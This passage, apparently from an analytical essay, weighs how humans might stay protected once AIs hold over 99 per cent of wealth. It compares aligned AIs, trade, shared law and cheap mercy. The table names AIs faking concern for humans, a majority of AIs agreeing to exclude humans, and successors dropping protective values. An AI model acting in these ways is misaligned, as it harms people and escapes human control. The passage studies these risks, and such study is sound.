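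Humans would have a small share of the wealth and might live very pleasantly on it. Their security would depend on AIs that held more than 99 per cent of the wealth and might no longer need anything from them. Human owners could slow the shift of wealth to AIs by keeping a legal claim on what the AIs produced, or by taxing it, but they would have to make those claims while governments still depended on humans.

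### What each kind of safety requires

These routes to safety depend on different things, and they would stop working at different times.

| Route to safety | What the AIs must value | What someone must check | When it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AIs are on humanity's side | human welfare, in one powerful AI or perhaps in many | that an AI's concern is genuine and not an act | when successors lose that concern |
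| Trade | almost anything, as long as they are patient | that each side delivers what it sold | when the resources humans use are worth more than their work |
| Shared law | peace and property among themselves | that most of the power still backs the law | when a majority can agree to leave humans out |
| Cheap mercy | human survival, at least slightly | that the AIs mean living people and not flattering simulations | when a race makes any delay expensive |

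Of the possible protections for humans, trade and law depend least on the AIs' values. They are also the easiest to check, because a court can tell, for example, whether a promised vaccine arrived. But both work best in the early years, while humans still own most things and AIs still need humans. Over longer periods, humans would depend on AIs that wanted them to live, and developers would have to instill that wish early, before the AIs became too capable to test.

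Even if AIs spared humans because doing so took few resources, that protection might not last. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for humans would care about them only slightly, and slight motives are the most likely to disappear when an AI designs its successor. AIs that still cared a little could reduce this risk by building protection for humans into an agreement that later generations could not easily change, such as the orders given to an enforcer the AIs built together. Humans would have the best chance of getting such a promise while the AIs still needed something from them.
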